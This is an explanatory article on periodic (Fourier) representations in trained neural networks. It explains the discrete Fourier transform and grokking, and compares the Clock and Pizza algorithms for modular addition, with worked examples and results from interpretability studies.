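# Fourier and other periodic representations found inside trained neural networks

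## Sines, cosines and circles as a way to write down numbers

An artificial neural network is a program built from many simple connected units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections until the program's outputs match a set of examples. The designers choose the examples and the overall layout, but they usually don't choose how the trained network represents quantities such as the 7 in 7 + 5, the month in a question about dates, or the position of a simulated animal in a room. Researchers have found trained networks representing many such quantities as sines and cosines, which amounts to placing each value at a point on a circle. *Harmonics of Learning* (Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues, 2023) lists examples from image recognition, arithmetic with remainders and navigation, along with similar wave-like filters in the visual cortex of cats, monkeys and mice.

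A number line seems a more natural way to store numbers than a circle, because it uses one quantity that grows with the number. A circle puts the last value next to the first, which suits months and modular addition, where sums wrap around. In modular addition, (a + b) mod p is the remainder after dividing a + b by p, so 9 + 5 on a twelve-hour clock gives 2. Circles also appear where nothing wraps around, as in the way language models store ordinary whole numbers.

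A neural network computes only with numbers, so it first converts each input item, such as the word "March" or the numeral "7", into a list of numbers called an embedding. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, compare a word's embedding to a basic definition that ignores context. The embedding then passes through layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds the results and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as replacing negative totals with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Finally, the network produces a raw score, called a logit, for each possible answer, and a standard formula converts these scores into probabilities.

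The activations in one layer are the coordinates of a point in a space with many dimensions. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers mostly study directions in that space. A Fourier feature is a direction, or a pair of directions, along which activity varies as a sine or cosine of the stored quantity. To learn what a layer contains, researchers train a linear probe, which predicts some property, such as whether the input number was even, from a weighted sum of the activations. To learn whether the network uses that information, they carry out a causal intervention. They delete part of the activity, replace it with activity recorded on another input, or push it along a chosen direction, and then check whether the output changes as predicted.

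### The discrete Fourier transform

Take a list of n values, v(0), v(1), …, v(n − 1). It could hold one neuron's activation for each of the numbers from 0 to n − 1. The discrete Fourier transform, or DFT, rewrites the list as a sum of waves. For each whole number k from 0 to n − 1 it computes

V(k) = Σ v(x) cos(2πkx/n) − i Σ v(x) sin(2πkx/n),

where both sums run over every x in the list. In words: multiply the list by a cosine that makes k full cycles over the range, add up the products, then do the same with a sine. The symbol i, the square root of −1, keeps the two totals together as one complex number. If the list has nothing in common with that wave, the products cancel and both totals come to zero.

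The frequency k is the number of cycles over the whole range. The period, n/k, is the number of steps in one cycle. The phase is where the wave is in its cycle at x = 0. The DFT needs both a sine and a cosine because a wave of arbitrary phase is a mixture of the two. The size of V(k) gives the wave's strength, and the angle of V(k) gives its phase. For a list of real numbers, k and n − k describe the same wave, so only frequencies up to n/2 are distinct.

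The twelve-entry list 1, 0, 1, 0, … has just two nonzero coefficients, one at k = 0, which records the average, and one at k = 6, where the period is 12/6 = 2. Most repeating patterns have more. A pattern that repeats every ten steps but isn't a smooth wave will generally have some strength at its harmonics, which are periods 5, 10/3, 5/2 and 2, as well as at period 10. In results about decimal numbers, a peak at period 2 or 5 may therefore come partly from a pattern in the last digit.

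The DFT rewrites a list in new coordinates (a change of basis) without losing information, and a matching formula turns the waves back into the original list. Every list can be written as a sum of waves, so writing a network's activity this way proves nothing by itself. The interesting case is when a few frequencies carry nearly all of the strength.

Small networks trained on arithmetic often receive each number x in "one-hot" form, as a list of n entries with a 1 in place x and 0 elsewhere. The list's DFT is cos(2πkx/n) − i sin(2πkx/n), which has size 1 at every k, so all frequencies are equally strong in the input. If the trained network has five strong frequencies, those five became stronger than the rest during training.

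### Putting a number on a circle

That last formula already contains the circle. For a fixed frequency k, it pairs each number x, apart from a minus sign, with the point

(cos 2πkx/n, sin 2πkx/n),

which lies on a circle of radius 1. Each increase of x by one turns the point through 360k/n degrees. With n = 12 and k = 1 the step is 30 degrees and the result is a clock face. With k = 2 the step is 60 degrees, the points for 1 and 7 coincide, and the circle has room only for the remainder mod 6. With k = 5 the step is 150 degrees, and the point visits all twelve positions, in a scrambled order, before it returns. When n is a prime number every frequency except zero behaves like that. Adding a to x always turns the point through the same angle, whatever x was and whether or not the sum wraps, so the arrangement has an obvious use for modular addition.

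A circle whose period is a whole number T determines only x mod T. Several circles together determine x modulo the least common multiple of their periods. For example, period 2 gives odd or even and period 5 gives the remainder mod 5. Together they determine the last digit, so an odd number that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 5 must end in 3. Periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 determine the last two digits, but they can't distinguish 14 from 114, which have the same position on each circle.

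A single circle of period 100 gives each number from 0 to 99 its own place, but neighbours are only 3.6 degrees apart, which makes them hard to distinguish, much as it is hard to read the minutes from a clock's hour hand. Suppose a network scores each candidate y for a stored number x by multiplying their matching coordinates and adding the products. The score is then cos(2π(x − y)/100), which is 1 for the right candidate and 0.998 for the number next to it, a gap that a little noise would erase. With circles of period 10 and period 2 added, the right candidate scores 3 and its neighbour scores 0.81. The next-highest score is now 2.81, for the number ten places away, so the margin has grown from about 0.002 to 0.19.

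### Tables that depend only on differences

The score in that example depended on x and y only through x − y. Write such scores in a square table, with a row for each x and a column for each y, and the result is a matrix whose entries depend only on the difference between row and column, counted mod n. Mathematicians call it a circulant matrix. Whatever the entries are, its eigenvectors are Fourier modes, the waves of the DFT. (An eigenvector is a list that the matrix turns into a scaled copy of itself, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue.)

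The proof takes one line. Let the entry in row x and column y be c(x − y), and apply the matrix to the wave w(y) = e^(2πiky/n), which packs a cosine and a sine into one complex number. With d = x − y,

Σ c(x − y) w(y) = w(x) · Σ c(d) e^(−2πikd/n).

The matrix multiplies the wave by a sum that does not depend on x, and that sum is the k-th DFT coefficient of the list c. This happens because the matrix adds up shifted copies of its input, and shifting a wave changes only its phase.

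Four items in a ring, such as the seasons, are enough to show the effect. The table records how strongly each pair of seasons goes together: c0 for a season with itself, c1 for adjacent seasons, and c2 for opposite ones.

```
c0  c1  c2  c1
c1  c0  c1  c2
c2  c1  c0  c1
c1  c2  c1  c0
```

| Eigenvector | Frequency | Eigenvalue | Value if c0 = 4, c1 = 2, c2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0 | c0 + 2c1 + c2 | 9 |
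| (1, 0, −1, 0) | 1, cosine | c0 − c2 | 3 |
| (0, 1, 0, −1) | 1, sine | c0 − c2 | 3 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 2 | c0 − 2c1 + c2 | 1 |

The first eigenvector has the same value for every season, so it doesn't distinguish them. If a system can store only two more numbers per season and keeps the eigenvectors with the largest remaining eigenvalues, spring gets the coordinates (1, 0), summer (0, 1), autumn (−1, 0) and winter (0, −1). These points lie in seasonal order around a circle, although the table contained only strengths of association.

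The cosine and the sine share an eigenvalue, so any rotation of the pair works equally well. The plane of the circle is fixed, but the angle of spring on it is arbitrary and could differ between two networks trained on the same table. The symmetry determines which waves are available, but their order depends on the entries, so the circle may not come first. If opposite seasons go together more than adjacent ones, say with c1 = 1 and c2 = 2, the eigenvalues become 8, 2, 2 and 4, and the alternating pattern of frequency 2 ranks above the circle.

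Several proposed explanations for Fourier features use this fact. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, apply it to text. Simple word-embedding models learn the leading eigenvectors of a table of how often words occur near one another, and for any two months, the entry in that table depends approximately only on how many months apart they are. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extend the argument to other symmetries, where objects called irreducible representations replace the waves.

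### Present, readable, used, built in

Saying that a network "has Fourier features" can mean that a periodic pattern is present, that the quantity can be read from it, that the network uses it, or that the designers put it there. Evidence for one of these claims often gives little support to the others.

The presence of a periodic pattern is the easiest thing to show. Researchers take the embeddings of, say, the numbers 0 to 999, apply the DFT to each coordinate, add up the squared strengths at each frequency and look for a Fourier spike, a peak at one period. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined. They also found these spikes in simple counts of how often each number occurs in the training text, so a spike alone is weak evidence that a network has learned anything about arithmetic.

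A linear probe tests whether the quantity can be read from the pattern. Fu and colleagues trained a transformer (the design behind most current language models) and an LSTM (an older design that processes text one step at a time) on the same ten billion tokens, or word-sized pieces of text. The LSTM's embeddings had more strength at period 10 than the transformer's. Yet a probe for the last digit did no better than guessing on the LSTM, while on the transformer it scored 85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. Fu and colleagues also proved that no linear probe for the remainder mod T can beat chance if the embeddings have no strength at period T or its harmonics, but that no amount of strength guarantees the probe will succeed.

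Their construction writes a number as n = r + Tm, where r is the remainder and m counts the completed blocks of T, and places n on a line at position Ar + Bm. When B is small, numbers with the same remainder lie close together and a probe can separate the groups. As B grows, each group spreads out until the groups interleave, but the spike at period T stays the same height because it depends only on A.

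A flexible enough probe can score well by fitting accidental patterns, so Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying networks' internals, recommend comparing its score with that of a probe trained on random labels. A low score does not prove that the information is absent, since it may be there in a form that a weighted sum misses. The shape of a representation can also suggest more information than can be read from it. Language models place the seven weekdays in a ring, but Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found that the ring behaves like seven separate states. Neither time of day nor uncertainty between two days produced points along the arcs between them.

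Only a causal intervention can show that a network uses the information a probe recovers. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) compares probing with intervention in image networks that count objects. In the final layer, probes accurately recovered the count from parts of the activity that no longer affected the answer. In middle layers, replacing activity changed the answer even where probes recovered little about the count.

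*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, handles questions such as "what month is six months after August?". The model holds the months in a readable circle, but it answers by ordinary addition, 6 + 8 = 14, and then converts 14 to February. The addition uses circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 instead of the twelve-month circle. When the researchers copied the relevant activity from a plain sum into a question about months, the model named the month matching that sum about as often as it normally answers such questions correctly.

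Interventions also have limits. If researchers delete a feature and the output stays the same, the network may still use that feature but have another way to compute the answer, as Barez and colleagues point out. If the output gets worse, the deletion may have also damaged something else. The evidence is stronger when a specific change to the network's activity changes the answer in the specific way researchers predicted.

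The remaining claim, that the designers built the pattern in, can be checked against the network's specification. For example, the original transformer received sines and cosines of each word's position as part of its input, so finding them there reflects a design decision. The spikes in the bare counts of numbers are an intermediate case, because no designer chose them but they were in the text before training began.

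## A small transformer that adds by rotation

The best-understood Fourier features are in a tiny transformer that adds two numbers mod 113. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out from the network's weights how it adds, then used that knowledge to track how the method developed during training. Two earlier groups had already seen numbers arranged in rings inside similar networks while studying grokking, in which a network starts to generalize long after it has fit its training data.

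### Grokking and the first rings

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in the gaps in tables such as the addition table mod 97. Every number was an arbitrary symbol, with no digits and no order, so the network could learn about a number only from the equations that contained it. In one run, the task was division mod 97 and the training set was half the table. The network got nearly all the training examples right within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it did little better than guessing until about step 100,000, and it needed close to a million steps to get those right too. Power and colleagues named this late jump grokking. Beckmann and Queloz write that it was discovered because a researcher forgot to stop a training run before leaving for vacation.

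Further training helped the network even when it got its training examples right and everything else wrong. Practitioners don't expect this, because such a network has usually just memorised the examples. The wait for improvement depended heavily on the amount of data. On a table of permutations, with 25 to 30% of the entries available, removing another 1% lengthened the median wait by 40 to 50%. Weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step, more than halved the data the network needed compared with most of the other training variations tested.

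Power and colleagues also plotted the output weights of a network trained on modular addition, showing each number as a point in two dimensions, using a method that keeps close neighbours together. The points formed a ring, and lines joining each number to the one 8 larger ran around the ring. For a modulus of 97, a circle of frequency 12 puts the numbers in this order, because adding 8 turns the point through 96/97 of a circle, just short of a full turn.

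In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on addition mod 53 and plotted its embeddings at several points in training, along the two directions in which the embeddings varied most. The plot had no visible structure while the network had only memorised its training pairs, but the points formed a circle when it began to answer every unseen pair correctly.

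They also gave an argument for why orderly embeddings help, based on a simpler network that first adds the two embeddings. Suppose the embeddings of 5 and 9 have the same total as those of 6 and 8. A network that has learned 6 + 8 must then give the same answer for 5 + 9, even if that pair was never in its training set. This explains why structure leads to generalisation, but not what a transformer does with a ring.

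### The Clock algorithm

*A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (Nanda and Lieberum, 2022) gave the first account of the algorithm. Lieberum had noticed that the network's weights and activations were strongly periodic, and Nanda worked out what the periodicity was for. They called the algorithm Fourier multiplication, but it is now usually called the Clock algorithm, a name that comes from *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023).

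For a frequency k, a step of one corresponds to the angle w = 2πk/p. The embedding turns a into (cos(wa), sin(wa)) and b into (cos(wb), sin(wb)). This is easy for a network with one-hot inputs because its embedding is a lookup table that can hold any values.

The network then needs the angle of the sum. Two identities from school trigonometry supply its coordinates:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

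sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The hard part is that each term multiplies a function of a by a function of b. A weighted sum can't do that, so the transformer has to use its nonlinear parts. The wrap-around needs no extra computation on a circle.

To score a candidate answer c, the network uses a third identity:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

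For any given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so they can be output weights, and the whole step is a weighted sum. The network does all this at several frequencies at once and adds the results. If the frequencies have equal weight, the logit for c is proportional to

Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p),

where the sum runs over the chosen frequencies k. Every term equals 1 when c is the right answer, and less than 1 otherwise if p is prime.

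The sum 5 + 4 mod 7 is small enough to work through by hand. At frequency 1 each step is 360/7, or about 51.4 degrees, so 5 is at 257.1 degrees and 4 is at 205.7. Together they make 462.9 degrees, which is one full turn plus 102.9, the position of 2. The network has only coordinates to work with: (−0.22, −0.97) for 5 and (−0.90, −0.43) for 4. The first identity gives (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22 and the second gives 0.97, and (−0.22, 0.97) is where 2 lies on the circle. The scores of the seven candidates are then:

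| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Frequency 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Frequencies 1 and 2 | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |
| All three | −0.50 | −0.50 | 3.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

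With frequency 1 alone, the right answer, 2, scores about 0.38 higher than its neighbours 1 and 3. Frequency 2 gives those neighbours low scores. Its highest-scoring wrong answers are 5 and 6, which score low at frequency 1, so adding the two frequencies together increases the lead to about 1.60. With all three frequencies, the wrong answers all get the same score, and the right answer leads them by 3.5.

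A single frequency mod 113 has the same weakness as the circle of period 100. The best wrong answer scores about 0.998, whichever frequency the network uses. A network could magnify this small gap with very large weights, but weight decay penalizes them. Adding frequencies widens the gap without such large weights. At frequency 14, the best wrong answer is eight places from the right one, because 14 × 8 = 112, one short of 113. At frequency 35, that same answer scores −0.990. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied uses frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer, sixteen places away, would score about 2.59.

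### Finding the algorithm in the weights

The network has a single transformer layer. Its four attention heads each form a weighted average of the vectors for a and b, and pass the results to 512 neurons, whose activations determine the 113 logits. Nanda and colleagues trained it with weight decay on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, for 40,000 epochs (passes through that training set). It fitted the training pairs early and generalised after about 10,000 epochs.

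Their first evidence was the spectrum of the embedding. Only six of the 56 distinct frequencies above zero had appreciable strength: the five already listed, which they called the key frequencies, and 31, which the later parts of the network barely used. The key frequencies recur through the network to the output. For example, one head's attention varies with the inputs at frequency 35, and the first neuron they plotted varies at frequency 42. A two-dimensional DFT of the logits over a and b has 12,769 components, and the only large ones are the twenty that correspond to the four products of sines and cosines at each key frequency.

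Spectra alone don't show that a network uses a pattern, so the researchers also checked the algorithm's steps one by one. The Clock algorithm predicts that the output weights consist of cos(wc) and sin(wc) at the key frequencies, for a total of ten directions. These reproduce the 113-by-512 table of weights from neurons to logits with an error under 0.55% of its size. The algorithm also predicts that the neurons supply cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)) along each direction. These functions explained between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance. At frequency 14, for instance, the measured signal was 44.6 cos(wa) cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa) sin(wb), while the identity for cos(w(a + b)) has two coefficients of equal size.

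The model produces about 1.4 million logits, one for each candidate answer to each input pair. A sum of five cosines of the form cos(w(a + b − c)), each with one fitted coefficient, explains 95% of their variance.

For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula containing only sines, cosines and their products at one frequency explained more than 85% of the variance. Neurons of one frequency also send their output almost entirely to the logit directions of that frequency, so the network does something like five separate computations, one for each frequency, and adds up their outputs.

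Nanda and colleagues found the necessary multiplication in two places. In two of the attention heads, the weight given to a over b is itself a wave in a minus the same wave in b. Multiplying that weight by the embeddings produces products of sines and cosines. The other two heads mostly amplify the embeddings. The neurons multiply as well, which surprised Nanda, because each one merely replaces negative totals with zero. Applied to 0.5 + cos(wa) + cos(wb), however, that operation gives approximately

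0.71 + 0.695 cos(wa) + 0.695 cos(wb) + 0.43 cos(wa) cos(wb),

and the last term is one of the products the algorithm needs.

Finally, the researchers changed the network and measured its loss, a penalty that is near zero when the network gives almost all its probability to the right answer. Giving all 113 answers equal probability would produce a loss of about 4.73.

| Change to the trained network | Loss |
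|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their fitted formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Replace the logits with the five fitted cosines | 0.000000047 |
| Remove all frequencies except the key ones from the logits | 0.000000072 |
| Keep only the ten predicted directions of neuron activity | 0.00000012 |
| Remove those ten directions and keep the rest | 5.27 |

The last two rows are the strongest evidence. Ten of the 512 directions are enough for near-perfect answers, and the rest together do worse than guessing. Removing any single key frequency from the logits also raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm. The small improvements elsewhere in the table carry less weight because every loss in those rows is already tiny, but they do suggest that the parts the Clock algorithm leaves out are mostly noise.

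To check that the result was not a fluke, Nanda and colleagues repeated the analysis on four more networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and on others with a different modulus, a second layer or more training data. In each of the four repeats, removing the key frequencies pushed the loss above 6, and removing all the others lowered it. Every network that generalised after training with weight decay used some version of the algorithm, but the sum of cosines fit some networks better than others. It explained 99.0% of the logits' variance in a network trained on 70% of the pairs, but only 63.9% in one trained on 80%. When they replaced weight decay with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, the embeddings no longer had just a few strong frequencies.

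*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) reports a similar pattern mod 97, based on one training run for each type of network. Five frequencies accounted for 98.5% of the strength in a transformer's embedding, although one of them was frequency zero, which is just a constant. The share was about 75% in plain networks without attention.

### Three phases of training

During grokking, a network's performance on unseen data appears flat for a long time, then improves suddenly. One proposed explanation was that training wanders at random among solutions that fit the training data until it finds one that generalises. Once Nanda and colleagues knew the finished network's key frequencies, they could test this explanation by measuring how much of the algorithm was present in copies saved earlier in training.

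The two main progress measures are restricted loss and excluded loss. Restricted loss is the loss after removing everything from the logits except a constant and the waves in a + b at the key frequencies. It is low if the Clock algorithm alone would give good answers. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after removing only the key frequencies from the logits. It is low if the network can still answer those pairs without the Clock algorithm, presumably because it has memorised them.

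During memorisation, up to about epoch 1,400, training loss and excluded loss fell together while restricted loss remained high. The network was fitting its training pairs without using the key frequencies.

Circuit formation lasted from then until about epoch 9,400. The ordinary training and test losses stayed flat during this phase, but excluded loss rose, which means the network's answers on the training pairs increasingly depended on the key frequencies. Restricted loss began to fall, and so did the total size of the weights. Nanda and colleagues infer that weight decay drove the change, because the Clock algorithm can fit the same data with smaller weights than memorisation can.

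Test performance jumped suddenly only in the cleanup phase, between about epochs 9,400 and 14,000. The network had largely learned the algorithm by then, but remaining memorisation still interfered with its answers to unseen pairs. As weight decay removed this memorisation, the total size of the weights dropped sharply and the embedding became concentrated in a few frequencies.

This is good evidence against the random-wandering account, since the measures moved steadily for thousands of epochs before test performance jumped. The four repeat runs went through the same phases. All of them finished memorising at around epoch 1,400, but the later phases came at different times. However, the measures can be computed only after training, because they require the key frequencies of the finished network. Nanda and colleagues had no way to predict when test performance would jump.

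The role of weight decay is also less settled than the three-phase account implies. Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked modular addition without weight decay or another form of regularization, such as dropout. Yet Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their million-step division run. Nanda and colleagues suggest that abrupt instabilities in training, which other researchers had observed in such runs, may have had a similar effect, but they did not test this.

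A network can learn Fourier features without grokking, the delay between fitting the training pairs and generalising to the test pairs. When Nanda and colleagues trained on 60% or more of the pairs, the network generalised almost at once and still learned the Clock algorithm. Yildirim (2026), in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, kept the original 30% of pairs and removed the delay by changing the architecture. When the network's internal vectors and output weights had a fixed length, accuracy on training and test pairs rose together from the start, and the network still used Fourier features. Forcing the attention step to weight all inputs equally also removed the delay.

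### What the study left open

The analysis does not explain why this network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The four repeats used 2, 9, 19 and 31; 40, 44 and 53; 31, 45, 49 and 52; and 17, 32, 42 and 51. The number of frequencies also varied, and Nanda and Lieberum could only describe it as arbitrary. The task gives no reason to prefer one frequency to another. If every number is multiplied by 3, mod 113, all the equations in the addition table remain true, but a wave of frequency 14 in the new numbers is a wave of frequency 42 in the old ones. A suitable multiplier can turn any non-zero frequency into any other, so the choice of frequencies has to come from the random starting weights, the random selection of training pairs, or both. Liu and colleagues had found a hint of this in their own network, whose embeddings showed some of the final structure before training began. *On the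 Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later traced the choice in a simpler network to each frequency's initial strength and phase in each neuron.

They also listed several unexplained features of the main network. They did not know why its embedding kept frequency 31 when its neurons did not use it, or the purpose of a group of neurons that matched no frequency and were active for every input. Around epoch 43,000, in a longer version of the run, the network began to attend to the equals sign and its losses shifted slightly, which they could not explain either. They also did not work out how the network had memorised its training pairs, although the account of grokking depends on memorisation being the less efficient solution.

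A larger gap concerns the neurons. Nanda and colleagues showed that the neurons' combined output contains cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), and they had the approximation above for how one neuron could contribute a product. But *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) argues that they never explained how hundreds of neurons add up to the clean result the algorithm requires, and offers an explanation based on numerical integration.

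It also left open how far the result extends to other networks. The repeated experiments used different moduli, depths and amounts of data, but the networks all had similar designs. *The Clock and the Pizza* found that networks with only slightly different architectures often add by another method, the Pizza algorithm, even though their embeddings also form circles.

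## Different circuits for the same modular addition

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained two one-layer transformers on addition mod 59. One had ordinary attention, like the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, and the other had attention fixed to weight the inputs equally. Both networks gave correct answers, but because its attention was fixed, the second could use only its neurons to compute the products that the Clock algorithm needs.

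### Adding by averaging

Zhong and colleagues named the second network's method the Pizza algorithm. The embedding again places a and b at the angles wa and wb on a circle, with w = 2πk/p. The network then averages the two points. Their average is inside the circle, at

cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The part in brackets is a point on the circle at half the angle of the sum. The factor in front moves this point towards the centre and, if negative, to the opposite side. The averages of all pairs with the same sum therefore lie on one line through the centre. If p is an odd prime, each sum has its own line, and the regions nearest to the lines look like slices of pizza. An average's distance from the centre is |cos(πk(a − b)/p)|, which is 1 when a = b and close to 0 when a and b are nearly opposite on the circle.

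Four pairs add up to 2 mod 7. At frequency 1, their averages are:

| Pair | Direction of the average | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 51.4° | 1.00 |
| 4 + 5 | 231.4° | 0.90 |
| 0 + 2 | 51.4° | 0.62 |
| 3 + 6 | 231.4° | 0.22 |

Doubling either direction gives 102.9 degrees, the position of 2. The network can double an angle approximately with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Two neurons that replace negative totals with zero can compute an absolute value, one handling the positive case and the other the negative case. For 4 + 5, the average is (−0.56, −0.70), and |−0.56| − |−0.70| = −0.14. The same operation on axes turned by 45 degrees gives 0.79. The point (−0.14, 0.79) is at about 100 degrees, close to the correct 102.9. The trained network used a more complicated combination of the same kind.

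The resulting logit for a candidate c is approximately

|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

This is the Clock logit multiplied by a factor that shrinks as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle. On a twelve-hour clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. With an odd modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite ones still produce a weak signal.

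Using several frequencies helps because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the fixed-attention network's embedding, accuracy fell to 32.8% overall and to zero for certain values of a − b. With three circles each, the fixed-attention network reached 91.4% and the ordinary network 100%. The fixed-attention network also had three extra circles at twice the main frequencies, which give their strongest signal for the pairs on which the main circles fail. Its accuracy was 16.7% with only the extra circles and 100% with all six.

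### Telling Clock from Pizza

Zhong and colleagues measured these differences in two ways. One, gradient symmetricity, compares how a logit responds to small changes in the embedding of a and in the embedding of b. The two responses are identical in a network that only adds the embeddings, but in a network that multiplies them, the response to one depends on the value of the other. The fixed-attention network scored 99.4% and the ordinary one 33.4%.

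Distance irrelevance measures how much the right answer's logit varies among pairs with the same a − b, relative to its variation over all pairs. A low score means a − b accounts for most of the variation, as expected from the Pizza algorithm. The fixed-attention network scored 0.17 and the ordinary one 0.85.

They also isolated each main circle of the fixed-attention network and compared the logits with both formulas. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the Clock formula about 75%. The Clock formula fits this well, despite being the wrong one, because the two formulas are correlated. The fading factor averages 2/π over all input pairs and its square averages 1/2, so each formula explains 8/π², or about 81%, of the other's variance.

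*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports the same overlap in synthetic data and uses a stricter test that measures how much adding Pizza terms improves a Clock fit. The improvement was 0.19 for synthetic Pizza logits but at most 0.0012 for the networks in that study, which added mod 31. In Nanda and colleagues' main network, their sum of cosines explained 95% of the logits' variance, more than it could in a pure Pizza network. Because of the overlap, the 63.9% fit in one of their other networks doesn't rule out Pizza.

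To see what determines which method a network learns, Zhong and colleagues mixed fixed and ordinary attention in different proportions. Networks with little ordinary attention mostly learned Pizza and those with a lot mostly learned Clock, with a fairly sharp transition between the two. Wider networks needed more ordinary attention to learn Clock. The proposed explanation is that widening a network gives its other layers more capacity, while each attention weight remains a single number. Some networks may use Clock at one frequency and Pizza at another.

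### Squared neurons and cancelling phases

A network can also produce Clock-like logits without any attention. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wrote down explicit weights for a network with one-hot inputs and a single layer of neurons that square their totals. Each neuron has a frequency k and two phases, φ and ψ. It receives cos(wa + φ) from a and cos(wb + ψ) from b, and its output weight for candidate c is cos(wc + φ + ψ). Squaring the total gives

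1 + ½ cos(2wa + 2φ) + ½ cos(2wb + 2ψ) + cos(w(a + b) + φ + ψ) + cos(w(a − b) + φ − ψ).

The product of two cosines is half the cosine of the difference of their angles plus half the cosine of the sum. Multiplying by the output weight therefore gives:

| Part of the square | Contribution to the logit for c |
|---|---|
| Constant | cos(wc + φ + ψ) |
| Wave in 2a | ¼ cos(w(2a − c) + φ − ψ) + ¼ cos(w(2a + c) + 3φ + ψ) |
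| Wave in 2b | ¼ cos(w(2b − c) − φ + ψ) + ¼ cos(w(2b + c) + φ + 3ψ) |
| Wave in a + b | ½ cos(w(a + b − c)) + ½ cos(w(a + b + c) + 2φ + 2ψ) |
| Wave in a − b | ½ cos(w(a − b − c) − 2ψ) + ½ cos(w(a − b + c) + 2φ) |

The needed term, ½ cos(w(a + b − c)), is the only one of these nine terms without a phase. Gromov chose φ and ψ at random for each neuron, so each unwanted term has a different phase in every neuron. Across N neurons, the needed terms add up to N/2 for the right answer, while the total of each unwanted term grows only like √N. Nine neurons per frequency can cancel all eight unwanted terms exactly if φ and ψ take every combination of 0, 120 and 240 degrees.

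Networks trained by plain gradient descent, with no weight decay, came close to this solution. In most neurons the output phase was nearly the sum of the two input phases. At the same width, the trained networks were more accurate than the random-phase version because training had adjusted the phases to cancel better. The same weights work with neurons that replace negative totals with zero, although Gromov needed more of them. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves, for odd prime moduli, that the probability of a right answer from such a network approaches 1 as its width grows. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) includes a similar proof for weights that follow square waves instead of smooth ones.

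In Gromov's solution φ and ψ are independent. If a network adds the two embeddings before they reach the neurons, each neuron must treat a and b alike, so φ = ψ. The phases then disappear from two more terms in the table, the waves in 2a − c and 2b − c. Together with the needed term, these make

cos²(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b − c)),

which is the Pizza logit with its fading factor squared. The same kind of neuron can therefore produce Clock-like or Pizza-like logits, depending on whether its two phases are independent or equal.

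### The shape of the neurons' inputs

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) measured the phases in trained transformers in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They considered neurons of one frequency, each of which receives the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b. They proved that if the two waves have equal phases, the input pairs lie on a disc, exactly like the averaged points of the Pizza algorithm. If the phases are independent, the pairs lie on a torus, the surface of a doughnut, because the circles for a and b remain separate. Neither case gives the single circle that the Clock algorithm predicts straight after attention.

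They trained 703 networks of each of four designs on addition mod 59: the two transformers, a plain network that adds the embeddings, and one that keeps the embeddings side by side. Most neurons had nearly equal phases in every design except the side-by-side network. By a statistical distance measure, the two transformers' phase patterns were 0.03 apart, and each was at least 0.17 from the side-by-side network's.

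Even the ordinary-attention network that Zhong and colleagues had released as their typical Clock resembled the Pizza network. At the one frequency examined, two directions explained over 99% of the variance in the neurons' inputs, and the points formed the same disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concluded that the Clock circuit "does not occur naturally in practice".

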